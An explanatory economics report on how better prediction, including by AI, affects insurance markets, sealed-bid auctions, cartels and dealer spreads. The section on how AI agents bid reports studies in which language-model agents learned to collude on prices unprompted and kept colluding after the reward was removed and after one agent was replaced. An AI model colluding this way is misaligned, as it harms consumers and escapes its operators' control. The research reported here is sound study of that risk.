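AI may give the advantage to insurers instead. Suppose a single insurer serves the town, and its customers all believe their risk is 25 percent. It can charge each of them 19, the most they will pay, and earn 3 per person. If it secretly acquires a predictor, it can sell only to the people with a 10 percent risk. It then earns 12.60 from each of them, or 6.30 per person in the town. The people who most need cover can't get it.

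This works only while customers are unaware of the predictor. Once they know about it, they can infer from an offer of insurance that they are low risks, and they won't pay more than 7.84. The insurer could also sell to the high-risk group for up to 29.44, but its average profit would be 2.64, less than it earned without the predictor. It would do better to promise to ignore its predictions, provided customers believed the promise.

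*Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a subtler version of this problem. A customer knows their own habits but not whether they have a hidden weakness, such as a tendency to inflammation. A monopoly insurer doesn't see either fact directly, but it alone knows how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose many careful people are careful because illness runs in their family. Their good habits might then offset their inherited weakness, so a customer's habits would not help predict their overall risk.

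The insurer earns most when customers believe their habits are uninformative about their risk, because it can then sell all of them full cover at the highest price they will pay. Rational customers won't always believe this, so the insurer conceals the true correlation between habits and risk only some of the time. It offers the same contract across one range of correlations, chosen so that habits are uninformative on average. Outside that range, it reveals the correlation and offers different contracts to different customers. It never earns less than it would if the correlation were public.

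Customers who believe whatever the insurer tells them do much worse. The insurer overstates the risk to people who are unlikely to need cover, selling them a lot of it at a high price, and understates the risk to people who are likely to need it, selling them very little.

Competition from insurers without the technology helps customers and raises total welfare. Forcing the insurer to publish its statistics also helps customers, but in this model it lowers total welfare. These results assume that the insurer can commit in advance to a rule for what it discloses. In ongoing work, Brunnermeier and colleagues find that an insurer that cannot commit gains much less from its statistics, but only if its customers draw correct conclusions from the contracts on offer. As a sign to look for in real markets, they suggest generous cover going mainly to the people least likely to claim. So far this is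 a theory, without data on how often insurers behave this way.

### What genetic prediction could do

The best evidence on how far prediction could favour insurance buyers comes from genetics. A *polygenic index* estimates a person's disease risk by adding up the small effects of a million or more genetic variants. Consumers can buy these estimates, often for less than $150, but many countries bar insurers from using them.

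*Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024; revised May 2026) measures how genetic prediction affects critical illness insurance. These policies pay a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses a listed condition, such as cancer or heart disease, and cover up to 100 million people worldwide. The paper uses data on about 447,000 participants of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a research project that links the genes of about 500,000 people to their medical records.

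The study modeled customers who buy a policy at 35 that covers them until 65. Insurers put them into risk classes using facts such as weight, smoking and family history. The standard class contains everyone whose estimated risk is within a quarter of the average, and they all pay the same price. The study estimated how much the true risks in that class would vary if customers also knew their polygenic index.

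It summarizes the answer with an *implicit tax*, the percentage by which a customer would overpay if the price had to cover everyone at least as risky as they are. Suppose a customer has a 5 percent risk, and people at or above that level have an average risk of 8 percent. If a contract pays $1 after a loss and collects a premium otherwise, the break-even premium is 5.3 cents for this customer and 8.7 cents for the group. The group's premium is 65 percent higher, so the implicit tax is 65 percent.

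The table shows the lowest implicit tax that anyone in the less risky 80 percent of the standard class faces. A market can serve more than the riskiest fifth only if some of these people accept a tax at least that high. The economist Nathaniel Hendren earlier found figures of 7 to 35 percent in markets that worked and 43 to 83 percent in markets that had collapsed.

| Illness covered | Buyers know today's index | Future index, lower estimate | Future index, upper estimate |
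|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 18% | 65% | 134% |
| Colorectal cancer | 27% | 62% | 410% |
| Breast cancer | 37% | 58% | 110% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 37% | 71% | Over 1,000% |
| Schizophrenia | 42% | 178% | Over 1,000% |
| Prostate cancer | 60% | 87% | 427% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 118% | Over 1,000% | Over 1,000% |
| Any of these, men | 31% | 54% | 244% |
| Any of these, women | 27% | 46% | 146% |

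Without genetic information, every figure would be 9 percent or less. If all customers knew today's index, most of these markets would be under some strain but below the level at which other markets have collapsed. If they knew a future index, every contract would reach that level. Real policies cover many illnesses, so the last two rows are the most relevant. On the lower estimate, a man near the low-risk end of the standard class would have an 8 percent chance of a covered illness by 65, and would pay the same premium as a man near the high-risk end with a 50 percent chance.

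The very large figures for Alzheimer's and schizophrenia need some caution, because both illnesses rarely begin during the years the policy covers, and dividing by such a small risk inflates the tax. The upper estimate also assumes that an index will eventually capture all the genetic influence found in twin studies. Azevedo and colleagues give no date for either estimate, and genetic prediction is less developed for people of non-European ancestry.

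The implicit tax doesn't measure how many people would stop buying, so the study also modelled a market in which 30 percent of people buy cover against heart disease. Using US survey data on health and attitudes to risk, it found that the share would drop to 21.4 percent if everyone knew their current index, and to zero if everyone knew either future index. Another model of demand could give different results.

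Adverse selection also depends on how many people take tests. If only 10 percent of customers knew their index, adverse selection would be low even with future technology. If 50 percent did, contracts that cover several illnesses would be just below the danger range on the lower estimate and inside it on the upper one. Low take-up helps explain why US insurers in this market still report claims at or below what they expected.

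AI could also narrow the gap by helping insurers predict risk better from the medical records they are allowed to use. Azevedo and colleagues doubt that this will happen quickly, since models that predict heart disease from ordinary health data have improved only modestly since 1998. Their assumption is reasonable given that history, but it is the one in the study that AI seems most likely to prove wrong. An insurer's records also change as a customer ages, while genes can reveal risks decades before an illness begins.

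### Do people act on bad news?

These estimates assume that people would use what they learn when they buy insurance. Huntington's disease is a good test of this assumption. It gradually destroys a person's ability to move and think, usually starting in middle age, and many patients need years of care. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation, and they can find out for certain from a genetic test whether they have it.

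*Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) followed about 1,000 Americans who had a parent with Huntington's disease but no symptoms themselves. About 10 percent of the general population had long-term care insurance, which helps pay for nursing homes and care at home, compared with 25 percent of people at risk of Huntington's. Among those who had learned that they carried the mutation, at least half had it.

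Chance decides which children inherit the mutation, so carriers and non-carriers should otherwise be similar. Among people who took the test, carriers were about 30 percentage points more likely to own the insurance. The evidence is weaker because only about a tenth of the participants took the test during the study, and the researchers had to infer most of the results from later symptoms or answers. Still, ownership rose mainly after testing, as one would expect if the news caused the increase.

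Oster and colleagues then estimated how many such customers a market could absorb. In their model, a monopoly insurer keeps selling to everyone as long as people with near-certain knowledge of a costly illness make up less than about 2.5 percent of the population. Above that threshold, it earns more by charging a much higher price and selling only to them. A different assumption about demand raises the threshold to 5 percent. In 2009, tests for the four most relevant diseases could have given only about 0.1 percent of people such knowledge.

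Azevedo and colleagues found serious trouble for the insurance market only when many more people had taken tests, but their customers learn much less from a polygenic index than Huntington's carriers learn from their test. Someone with a high polygenic index may never fall ill, whereas a Huntington's carrier who lives long enough almost certainly will. A few people with near-certain knowledge can therefore threaten a market as much as many people with a rough idea of their risk.

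### Predictions that prevent losses

The example so far assumes that people can't prevent a predicted loss. Suppose instead that people in the town could prevent a fire by spending 40 on rewiring. Without a prediction, rewiring isn't worthwhile, because insurance costs only 16. With a perfect prediction, the quarter of people who would otherwise have a fire pay 40, and everyone else pays nothing. Before anyone knows who will have a fire, this arrangement is worth about 89 to each person, compared with 84 under insurance without prediction. It remains better as long as rewiring costs less than about 55.

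The best result comes from insuring first and predicting afterwards. The insurer rewires the houses at risk, which costs an average of 10 per customer, and everyone is sure to end up with 90. Sydnor similarly wants insurers to use new technology to prevent losses rather than to select the best customers. *Loss of earning capacity in Denmark* (2025) suggests that disability insurers could offer help to customers whose predicted risk is above a cut-off, and notes that prevention may also reduce adverse selection by leaving less information about risk private.

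Competition can discourage insurers from investing in prevention. Chan (2026) points out in *Risk Design* that the best prevention programme may attract the people most likely to need it. Suppose a health plan must charge everyone the same premium. A tenth of its members have diabetes and cost $9,000 a year each, and the rest cost $1,000, for an average of $1,800. A new programme then reduces the cost of each member with diabetes to $8,000, including the cost of the programme. If the programme's reputation doubles the share of members with diabetes, the plan's average cost rises to $2,400, and it loses money despite improving its members' health.

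Chan describes how this leaves competing insurers to choose between weakening prevention, ending separate plans for different risks, and subsidizing high-risk members. The problem arises only when high-risk people value the prevention more than others do. A programme that lowers claims without especially appealing to them, such as better fraud checks or safer equipment in every home, would not deter insurers. More generous cover also encourages prevention, because an insurer that pays more of each bill saves more by preventing it.

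### Banning the use of data

Many governments forbid insurers to use genetic prediction. According to Azevedo and colleagues, the United States forbids it for health insurance, while Canada and France have broader bans. Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden generally forbid it but make exceptions for large policies or for certain conditions such as Huntington's.

A ban works if few customers have the information or if it reveals only small differences in their risks. In the town with 21 and 29 percent risks, a ban would keep everyone insured at a price of 16, although insurers that could see the risks would charge the two groups different prices. With 10 and 40 percent risks, a ban makes things worse. Low-risk people leave and can't buy full cover at a fair price, while high-risk people still pay 25.60. Oster and colleagues reach the same conclusion for long-term care insurance, where a ban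 helps high-risk people below the threshold but helps nobody above it.

The exceptions in Britain and elsewhere make sense because people who learn they are at high risk gain most from buying very large policies. Letting insurers ask about that risk when someone applies for such a policy removes much of the danger while protecting ordinary customers.

A government could ban the tests themselves, so that neither insurers nor customers would know the results. Friedman doubts that one country could enforce this, since people could get tested somewhere with looser rules. A ban would also deny people information that might protect their health.

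### Making everyone join the pool

If everyone in the town must buy full cover for 16, everyone ends up with 84, however well anyone can predict fires. This is the only remedy here that still works if prediction is perfect. But with perfect prediction, three quarters of the town would know they were paying for other people's fires, so the premium would become a tax. It depends on a government that can make people pay and voters who keep supporting it.

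Publicly funded health care does this through taxation. Azevedo and colleagues note that the National Health Service provides most health care in Britain, and only 7 percent of people have private health insurance. The US Affordable Care Act tried to do the same through private companies. According to Friedman, it banned insurers from charging sick people more, limited premiums for old people to three times those for young people, and fined people who didn't buy cover. Economists wanted the fine because healthy young people would otherwise leave. The fine became one of the most controversial parts of the law, and Congress later reduced it to zero.

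Competing insurers in a compulsory pool also need protection from attracting too many sick customers. The usual method is *risk adjustment*, which pays plans more for members who are likely to cost more. Better prediction should make these payments more accurate, but Chan (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals*, finds that greater accuracy can also reduce what a plan gains from keeping members well. If a plan prevents a member's diabetes this year and the formula is recalculated next year, the plan receives less for that member. Chan proposes basing payments on profits and losses over the whole time a member stays with a plan.

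### Signing before the news arrives

The remaining remedy is to insure against the prediction itself. In *Genetic Insurance*, the economist Alex Tabarrok describes his 1994 proposal for doing this. A customer pays a small fee before taking a genetic test. If the result is bad, they receive enough money to cover the higher health premiums that follow. If it is good, they lose the fee but pay lower premiums from then on.

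In the town, a fee of 9.60 from each person would fund a benefit of 19.20 for anyone who turned out to have a 40 percent risk. That person would pay the fee, receive the benefit and buy fire insurance for 25.60, ending with 84. Someone with a 10 percent risk would pay the fee and then 6.40 for insurance, also ending with 84. People could learn their risks, and insurers could use them, without anyone losing protection.

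John Cochrane later extended the idea to any news about health. Under his plan, a customer whose health worsens gets a lump sum large enough to cover the increase in premiums at any insurer. For example, someone whose diagnosis added $2,000 a year to their premiums for 20 years would receive about $40,000, ignoring interest. The customer has lifelong protection but can change insurers at any time.

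Guaranteed-renewable policies already do part of what Tabarrok's plan would do. Many critical illness insurers set a schedule of premiums when someone first buys and let them renew until a certain age, whatever happens to their health. A 35-year-old who buys before taking a genetic test is therefore protected against a bad result. But someone who gets a good result can leave for a cheaper insurer, and then the remaining premiums no longer cover the remaining customers' claims. Tabarrok's plan avoids this by collecting the fee before the test, so a customer with a good result can't take it back.

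Customers must sign all these contracts before they learn their risk, and the insurer must be able to check that they did. A law that let insurers know who had taken a test would help, though Friedman recognizes that people could get around it by testing secretly or abroad. Someone whose parent has Huntington's disease is already too late to buy at the ordinary price.

Insuring people before they learn their risk is harder when AI can predict it from existing records. A customer can sign a contract the day before a genetic test. But an AI system could estimate risk from medical records, purchases or messages that already exist, and a better version might produce a different estimate next year. The insurer would have no test to ask about, and the customer might have seen the estimate just before signing. Contracts would therefore have to begin early in life, perhaps with parents buying for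 their children, and cover later improvements in prediction as well as later illness.

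## What happens to sealed bids when a rival can predict them?

In a sealed-bid auction, as in insurance, people commit before they know something important. Each bidder submits one offer without seeing the others, and the highest offer wins. The winner pays their own bid in a *first-price* auction and the highest losing bid in a *second-price* auction. A government buying a road or a school can run either auction in reverse, so that the lowest bidder gets the contract.

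Predicting a rival's bid is very profitable in a first-price auction, but it is usually worthless in a second-price auction, at least when bidders know what the item is worth to them.

### Why bidders hold back

Suppose Anna and Ben want the same painting. Its value to each is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and each knows only their own value. Learning Ben's value would not change what the painting is worth to Anna.

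In a first-price auction, Anna would make no profit by bidding her full value, so she bids less. If Ben always bids half his value, his bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2, and a bid of *b* beats him with probability 2*b*. If the painting is worth *v* to Anna, she expects a profit of

2*b*(*v* − *b*),

which is highest when *b* is *v*/2. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so bidding half is an equilibrium, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller expects 1/3. Anna and Ben expect 1/6 each.

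Anna's and Ben's low bids don't waste anything, because each bids half of what the painting is worth to them, so it always goes to whoever values it more. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), which simulates AI models bidding to answer users' questions, points out that questions go to the wrong model only when some bidders hold back more than others.

### When Ben can predict Anna's bid

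Suppose Ben can predict Anna's bid exactly and wins ties. He matches her bid if the painting is worth at least that much to him, and otherwise lets her win. If it is worth 0.8 to Anna and 0.5 to Ben, she bids 0.4 and he wins at that price. One time in four, the painting goes to the person who values it less.

Fischer, Güth and colleagues work out the consequences in *Auctions with Leaks about Early Bids*. The price is now always Anna's bid, so the seller's expected revenue falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Ben's expected profit rises from 1/6 to 7/24, and Anna's falls from 1/6 to 1/12. Together the three lose 1/24, because the painting sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

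Anna's best bid is still *v*/2 even when she knows that Ben can predict it. A bid of *b* now wins only if Ben's value is below *b*, which has probability *b* instead of 2*b*. This halves her chance of winning with any bid she might sensibly make, so her expected gain, *b*(*v* − *b*), is still highest at *v*/2. Ben therefore gains just as much from the predictor whether or not Anna knows about it. This result depends on the values being evenly spread, or following one of a few similar patterns. With other distributions, Anna might do better to bid more or less than before.

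Ben's predictor doesn't have to be very good, either. If it reveals Anna's bid only with probability *p*, the seller loses *p*/12 on average, so a predictor that works one time in ten causes a tenth of the loss that a perfect one would. If its estimates are always slightly wrong, Ben can allow for the error by adding a small margin to his bid.

Fischer and colleagues tested this on students in Germany, who bid for items worth between 20 and 120 units. When the second bidder had a 75 percent chance of seeing the first one's bid, the second bidder's average profit rose from 13.1 to 20.6. The first bidder's fell from 12.3 to 9.0, and the seller's revenue fell from 58.7 to 52.7. As the theory predicts, first bidders did not systematically change their bids.

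Corrupt officials can have the same effect as a predictor if they tell a favoured firm what its rivals have bid. A firm that receives leaks has reason to bid last, just before the deadline. In *Stealed-bid Auctions*, Ivanov and Nesterov (2019) looked for signs of leaks in 600,000 Russian procurement auctions. They estimated that about 9 percent of the auctions were exposed to leaks, which raised prices by 1.5 percent overall. The share is uncertain because they had no confirmed cases to train a model on, and Fischer and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 percent from the same research.

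### When Ben knows Anna's value but not her bid

Ben might infer what the painting is worth to Anna without seeing her bid. If she doesn't suspect this, he can halve that value to find her bid. If she does know, always bidding half her value is no longer an equilibrium, because Ben would plan to match that bid and she could beat him by bidding slightly more.

Anna has to randomize her bid instead. If the painting is worth 0.8 to her, she bids somewhere between 0.40 and 0.64, so Ben can no longer be sure of winning with 0.40. Her expected profit is still only 1/12, so randomizing doesn't recover the profit she lost. But it cuts Ben's expected profit from 0.292 to 0.201 and raises the seller's revenue to 0.369, more than the seller gets when nobody can predict bids.

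If Anna and Ben know each other's values, the one with the higher value bids just above the other's value. The seller receives the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3, and each bidder's expected profit is again 1/6. Partial knowledge on both sides can be worse than full knowledge or none. In *Multidimensional private value auctions*, Fang and Morris (2005) study auctions in which each bidder gets a rough signal of the other's value. A first-price auction may then give the item to the bidder who values it less, or have no equilibrium.

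The seller might also have a predictor. A seller who knew both bidders' values could offer the painting to the keener bidder for just under the most that person would pay, as in personalized pricing. The seller would then earn 2/3 and leave the bidders with nothing. Sealed bids help a seller learn these values, since *Private From Whom?* (2025) notes that a sealed first-price auction reveals more to the auctioneer than one in which the price falls until somebody accepts. A seller who has watched Anna bid many times can work out what she thought each item was worth by doubling her bid.

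| What people know | Seller | Anna | Ben | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own values | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Ben predicts Anna's bid | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.292 | 0.042 |
| Ben infers Anna's value, and she knows it | 0.369 | 0.083 | 0.201 | 0.013 |
| Anna and Ben know both values | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| The seller knows both values | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anna could also mislead the predictor. *Strategic Leaks in First-Price Auctions and Tacit Collusion* studies a spy who may secretly work for the bidder they are spying on and report a false bid. If Ben believed Anna was bidding 0.2 when she was bidding 0.4, he would bid 0.2 and lose a painting he might have been willing to buy for 0.4.

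### Why the second-price rule helps

In a second-price auction, Anna should bid exactly what the painting is worth to her, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If she bid less, she might lose a painting she could have had for less than its worth to her, and if she bid more, she might have to pay more than that.

In a second-price auction, her best bid is her own value whatever Ben bids, so predicting his bid would not help her. If his bid is below her value, she wins and pays his bid. If it is above her value, she is better off losing. The seller still expects revenue of 1/3, and each bidder still expects a profit of 1/6.

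In a second-price auction, a bidder who knows he will lose can still decide what the winner pays. Suppose Ben predicts that Anna will outbid him. If he bids just below her out of spite, she pays almost her full bid, so she has reason to bid only half her value. The result is then the same as if he could read her bid in a first-price auction. If he bids zero as a favour, she gets the painting for nothing. In the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, 61 percent of bids from people in Ben's position were honest, as spiteful as possible or as generous as possible. The second-price rule also doesn't protect Anna from a dishonest seller, who could predict her bid and plant a false one just below it.

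In *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2025) examine which designs still work when bidders may see one another's moves. Second-price auctions and auctions in which the price rises until one bidder is left still work, but first-price auctions can fail. A *Dutch auction*, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, can work if only one bidder acts at a time, because there is then no simultaneous move to observe.

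An auction design that is secure against leaks may still be vulnerable to prediction. If Ben could predict that Anna would accept at 0.4, he could accept just before the price got there. Encrypting bids has the same limit, because it hides a bid but not the bidder's habits and costs, which a rival might use to predict it.

### When nobody is sure what the item is worth

Unlike Anna and Ben, oil companies bidding for a tract of seabed are competing for something worth roughly the same to all of them, but none of them knows how much oil is there. Suppose a tract is worth $10 million and three companies estimate its value at $7 million, $10 million and $13 million. The estimates are right on average, but if each company bid its own estimate, the most optimistic one would win the tract and lose $3 million. This is the *winner's curse*. A sensible bidder takes into account that winning probably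 means the others had lower estimates.

The winner's curse is worse for a company whose rival knows more. Suppose a tract is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and only one of two bidding companies knows its value. In equilibrium, the informed company bids half the tract's value, and the uninformed company bids a random amount between 0 and 1/2. If the uninformed company bids *b*, it wins when the tract is worth less than 2*b*. Such tracts are worth *b* on average, so the company breaks even.

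The less-informed company has to keep its bid unpredictable. If the informed company could predict that bid, it would top it whenever the tract was worth more. The less-informed company would then win only tracts worth no more than it bid, so it would stop bidding.

| Who knows the tract's value | Informed company's profit | Other company's profit | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | None is informed | 0 | 1/2 |
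| One company | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| One company, which also predicts its rival's bid | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both companies | 0 | None is uninformed | 1/2 |

The seller earns less when one company can predict the tract's value better than its rival, and earns nothing if that company can also predict the rival's bid. A second-price rule would not reliably help, because the uninformed company would break even whatever it bid. If it won, it would pay exactly what the tract was worth, so it might bid high or not bid at all.

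Hendricks and Porter found a real case of this in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*. Between 1959 and 1969, the US government sold leases on tracts off Louisiana and Texas that were next to tracts where companies had already found oil or gas. Companies that owned a neighbouring tract had learned about the area by drilling there, while other bidders had to rely on seismic surveys and what they could see of production on the neighbouring tracts.

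The neighbours made large profits and kept about 44 percent of the tracts' value. The other companies made almost nothing on average. Their results fit the winner's curse, because they lost money on tracts where no neighbour had bid and made money when they outbid one. The government kept 66 percent of the value of these tracts, compared with 77 percent in areas where nobody had drilled and companies were about equally informed.

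The evidence is good because the researchers could identify the better-informed companies and later see how much oil the tracts produced. They found that the neighbours' bids helped predict a tract's profitability, while the other companies' bids added little. The less-informed companies still bid for more than two thirds of the tracts. If they had always stayed away, neighbours could have bought good tracts at the minimum price, which would have given outsiders a reason to bid.

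Better AI might let outsiders estimate a tract's value from public data, which would reduce the neighbours' advantage and raise government revenue. An AI system that improved only the neighbours' estimates, or predicted what outsiders would bid, would increase that advantage and lower revenue.

### When transparency helps a cartel

The oil companies may not all have been competing. More than one company owned land next to 74 of the tracts, but fewer than a quarter of those tracts attracted bids from more than one neighbour. Profits on the 74 tracts were not significantly lower than on tracts with a single neighbour. Hendricks and Porter think the neighbours probably coordinated their bids, which the law allowed them to do through a consortium.

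When firms can't enforce an agreement to keep prices high, each has a reason to cheat by secretly offering a discount. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a month by charging a high price. A firm that cheats earns 20 a month until its rival notices, and nothing after that. If the market has a 10 percent chance of disappearing each month, honouring the agreement earns an expected 100 in total. Cheating earns about 94 if the rival takes six months to notice, and 104 if it takes seven. Anything that exposes discounts sooner can therefore sustain the agreement.

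Denmark's competition authority seems to have raised concrete prices by accident. In October 1993, it decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that builders would shop around. Until then, firms had posted list prices and given customers large, confidential discounts. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report that prices rose 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 or 2 percent.

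Construction was recovering at the time, which might explain some of the increase. But concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, the plants had plenty of spare capacity, and cement was getting cheaper. Prices also rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local suppliers. This is only one industry, but the explanation that publication helped firms stop competing is convincing. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

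The Danish figures were about three months old when published. A firm with a good predictor might infer a rival's secret discounts much sooner from its deliveries or lost customers, without help from the government.

### When a cartel needs secrets

More information can also break a cartel. According to *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018), transparency makes cheating easier to detect and helps firms choose the most profitable joint price, but it also lets each firm see when it would gain most from cheating.

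The last effect can dominate when firms agree to stay out of one another's home markets. Suppose a raid on a rival's market earns 25 when demand there is strong and 5 when it is weak, and both are equally likely. Being caught costs the raider future profits worth 18. A firm that doesn't know the state of demand expects to earn 15 from a raid, which is less than 18, so it stays out. A firm that can infer demand from its rival's sales and prices waits until demand is strong and then raids.

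Real cartels have deliberately kept such information from their members. Makers of isostatic graphite passed around a calculator into which each firm secretly typed its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Each firm could work out its own market share but not any other firm's. This secrecy is hard to explain if more transparency always helps a cartel, though it doesn't prove that the members were worried about raids.

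A bidding ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori also relied on a secret bid. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) reconstructs the case from court records. Local builders took turns winning public contracts, and the lowest losing bid usually exceeded the winning bid by less than 1 percent of the maximum price. In 2006 they bid for a housing project about 17 times the usual size, which made cheating much more tempting. The chosen winner bid 630 million yen and kept the figure secret. On the day of the auction, an organizer told the others to bid more than 700 million. The ring had also collected the others' building plans so that they could not estimate the cost.

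Their model shows why secrecy was worth so much. Suppose staying in the ring is worth 100 to a member, the work costs nothing and the town will pay up to 180. If the other members know the intended winner's bid, it can't be above 100, because one of them would undercut it and accept being thrown out of the ring. If the intended winner draws a secret bid at random from a suitable range between 100 and 180, the bid can average about 159, because a member who wants to undercut it must either risk losing the auction or bid so low that winning gains them little.

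If the other builders had been able to predict the ring's secret bid, the ring would have had to charge the town less. The ring could have prevented them from predicting the bid by choosing it truly at random, at least until someone wrote the number down.

A shared pricing algorithm could give a cartel some of the benefits of both transparency and secrecy. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) model an algorithm that observes market conditions and selectively discloses them to competing firms. The best disclosure policy for the cartel reveals conditions up to a threshold and hides differences above it. Prices then change less often and can exceed the monopoly price. In their model, a more accurate algorithm harms consumers whenever it would harm them under a monopoly.

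### How AI agents bid

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, by Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), tested five language models, all well behind today's best. GPT-5-mini, the only one that reasoned at length before answering, bid almost exactly in line with theory when it was given its own value for the item. The others made larger mistakes. All five suffered more from the winner's curse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do.

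A model that bids correctly can still be predictable. If it always bids half of what an item is worth to it, a rival who infers that value also knows the bid. *A3M* (2026) describes a bidder that uses past auctions to model its opponents, then chooses the best response to what it expects them to do next.

The clearest commercial example comes from blockchains, where traders submit sealed first-price bids to have a profitable transaction included. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes research in which a fairly simple machine-learning model predicted the winning bids from past data, and using its predictions to bid could increase profits. These auctions give a model many comparable bids to learn from, but it would have much less data for a contract to build an unusual bridge.

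AI agents can also learn to collude without being told to. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found this in simulated electricity auctions, particularly when limits on the power network protected some sellers from competition. Earlier evidence is mixed. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that some learning algorithms collude, but that collusion can disappear if the algorithms experiment enough or if developers move them from a simulation to a market they weren't trained on.

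Some differences between agents can also weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical language-model agents that gave weight to future profits colluded, keeping their prices above the competitive level. Collusion was weaker when the two agents gave different weights to future profits. Pairing models of different sizes did not prevent it, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices.

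*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models sellers whose algorithms set both product prices and bids for advertising space. If the algorithms learn to collude by keeping advertising bids low, the sellers' costs fall, and shoppers can end up paying less than they would under full competition. The platform that sells the advertising loses revenue.

Once agents have learned to collude, replacing one of them may not end the collusion. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), language-model agents that had colluded for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when they were told it had. When the researchers replaced one agent, the other still colluded. Erasing the agents' entire memory ended the collusion, but erasing only part of it often did not.

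## Can trading and short-term lending survive unequal foresight?

A bidder who fears a better-informed rival can stay out of the auction. A dealer in a financial market is more exposed, because she posts a buying price and a selling price, then trades with whoever turns up. Some customers trade with her only because they know something she doesn't.

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that this risk alone forces the dealer to charge for trading. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. A share *m* of customers know its value, and the rest buy or sell at random. Competition keeps the dealer's average profit at zero, and she has no other costs. The next customer buys with probability (1 + *m*)/2 if the asset is worth 100 and (1 − *m*)/2 if it is worth 0. After a customer buys, the chance that the asset is worth 100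 is (1 + *m*)/2, so the dealer breaks even by selling at 50(1 + *m*). By the same reasoning, she breaks even by buying at 50(1 − *m*). The gap between the two prices, called the *spread*, is 100*m*.

If 10 percent of customers are informed, the dealer sells at 55 and buys at 45. Each informed customer gains 45, and the other customers, who outnumber them nine to one, lose an average of 5 each, so she breaks even. If the informed share rose to 20 percent without her knowledge, she would lose an average of 5 per customer until she noticed and widened the spread.

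Glosten and Milgrom prove that the market never closes if the uninformed have to trade at any price, but most people can refuse to trade. Suppose each uninformed customer's benefit from trading, perhaps because they need cash for a house, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. Customers leave if half the spread is more than their benefit. The dealer then has to recover her losses from fewer people, so she widens the spread again.

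| Share of customers who are informed | Spread if the others must trade | Spread if the others can leave | Uninformed customers who still trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5.3 | 93% |
| 10% | 10 | 11.5 | 86% |
| 20% | 20 | 27.6 | 65% |
| 25% | 25 | 40 | 50% |
| 27.6% | 27.6 | 55 | 31% |
| 28% | 28 | No spread breaks even | 0% |

This is adverse selection, as in insurance, and the last step is abrupt. A market that closes may stay closed, because dealers learn from trades and a closed market has none. While the market is open, each trade reveals a little of what informed traders know. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that doubling a small share of informed traders roughly doubles the initial spread but cuts the number of trades needed to reveal what they know by about three quarters. An uninformed customer who can wait will therefore lose less, unless informed traders keep discovering new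 facts.

Glosten and Milgrom note that the informed customers may just be unusually good at interpreting public information, as an AI trader might be. If the dealer had an equally good system, she would also know the asset's value and could buy and sell at that price, so the danger to the market comes from the difference in ability between the dealer and her customers.

### Why anyone trades at all

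Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that purely speculative trade should not happen between rational people. Suppose two investors research a share and would trade it only for profit. One thinks it is worth 55 and the other 45, so the first offers to buy it for 50. The offer suggests that the buyer has found good news, which should make the seller reconsider, and the seller's willingness to sell should likewise make the buyer suspect bad news. One's profit is the other's loss, so once each accounts for what the other's willingness to trade reveals, they can't both expect to gain. The theorem assumes that they agreed on the odds before doing their research, and that their rationality and willingness to trade are common knowledge.

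If people's only reason to trade were to profit from what they know, and none of them overrated their own judgment, there would be no trade for a better predictor to destroy. Real markets depend on customers who have another reason to trade, such as a job loss or a need to save, or who overrate their own judgment. How much unequal foresight a market can survive depends on how much these customers will pay to keep trading.

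### What happens when information gets cheap

Prices can't reveal all information if it is costly to gather. If they did, anyone could learn it from prices, and nobody would pay for research. But without research, prices would reveal nothing, and research would be very profitable. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described this paradox in 1980. Economists usually resolve it by assuming that some people trade for reasons unrelated to the information, which makes prices imprecise enough for research to be profitable. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) reaches a similar result without such traders by changing the usual assumption about investors' attitudes to risk.

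Lower research costs can close a market part of the time. In the dealer's example, suppose a customer can learn the asset's value for 30. Customers will pay for this research until a quarter of them are informed, because the spread is then 40 and knowing the value earns 50 − 20 = 30. If AI cuts the cost to 11, knowing the value still earns about 22 even when the informed share reaches its limit of 27.6 percent, so more customers would pay and the dealer would have to stop trading. But nobody would pay for research if the market were sure to be closed. In equilibrium, the dealer trades only about half the time, so customers who spend 11 have roughly an even chance of making 22. As research becomes nearly free, the dealer almost never trades.

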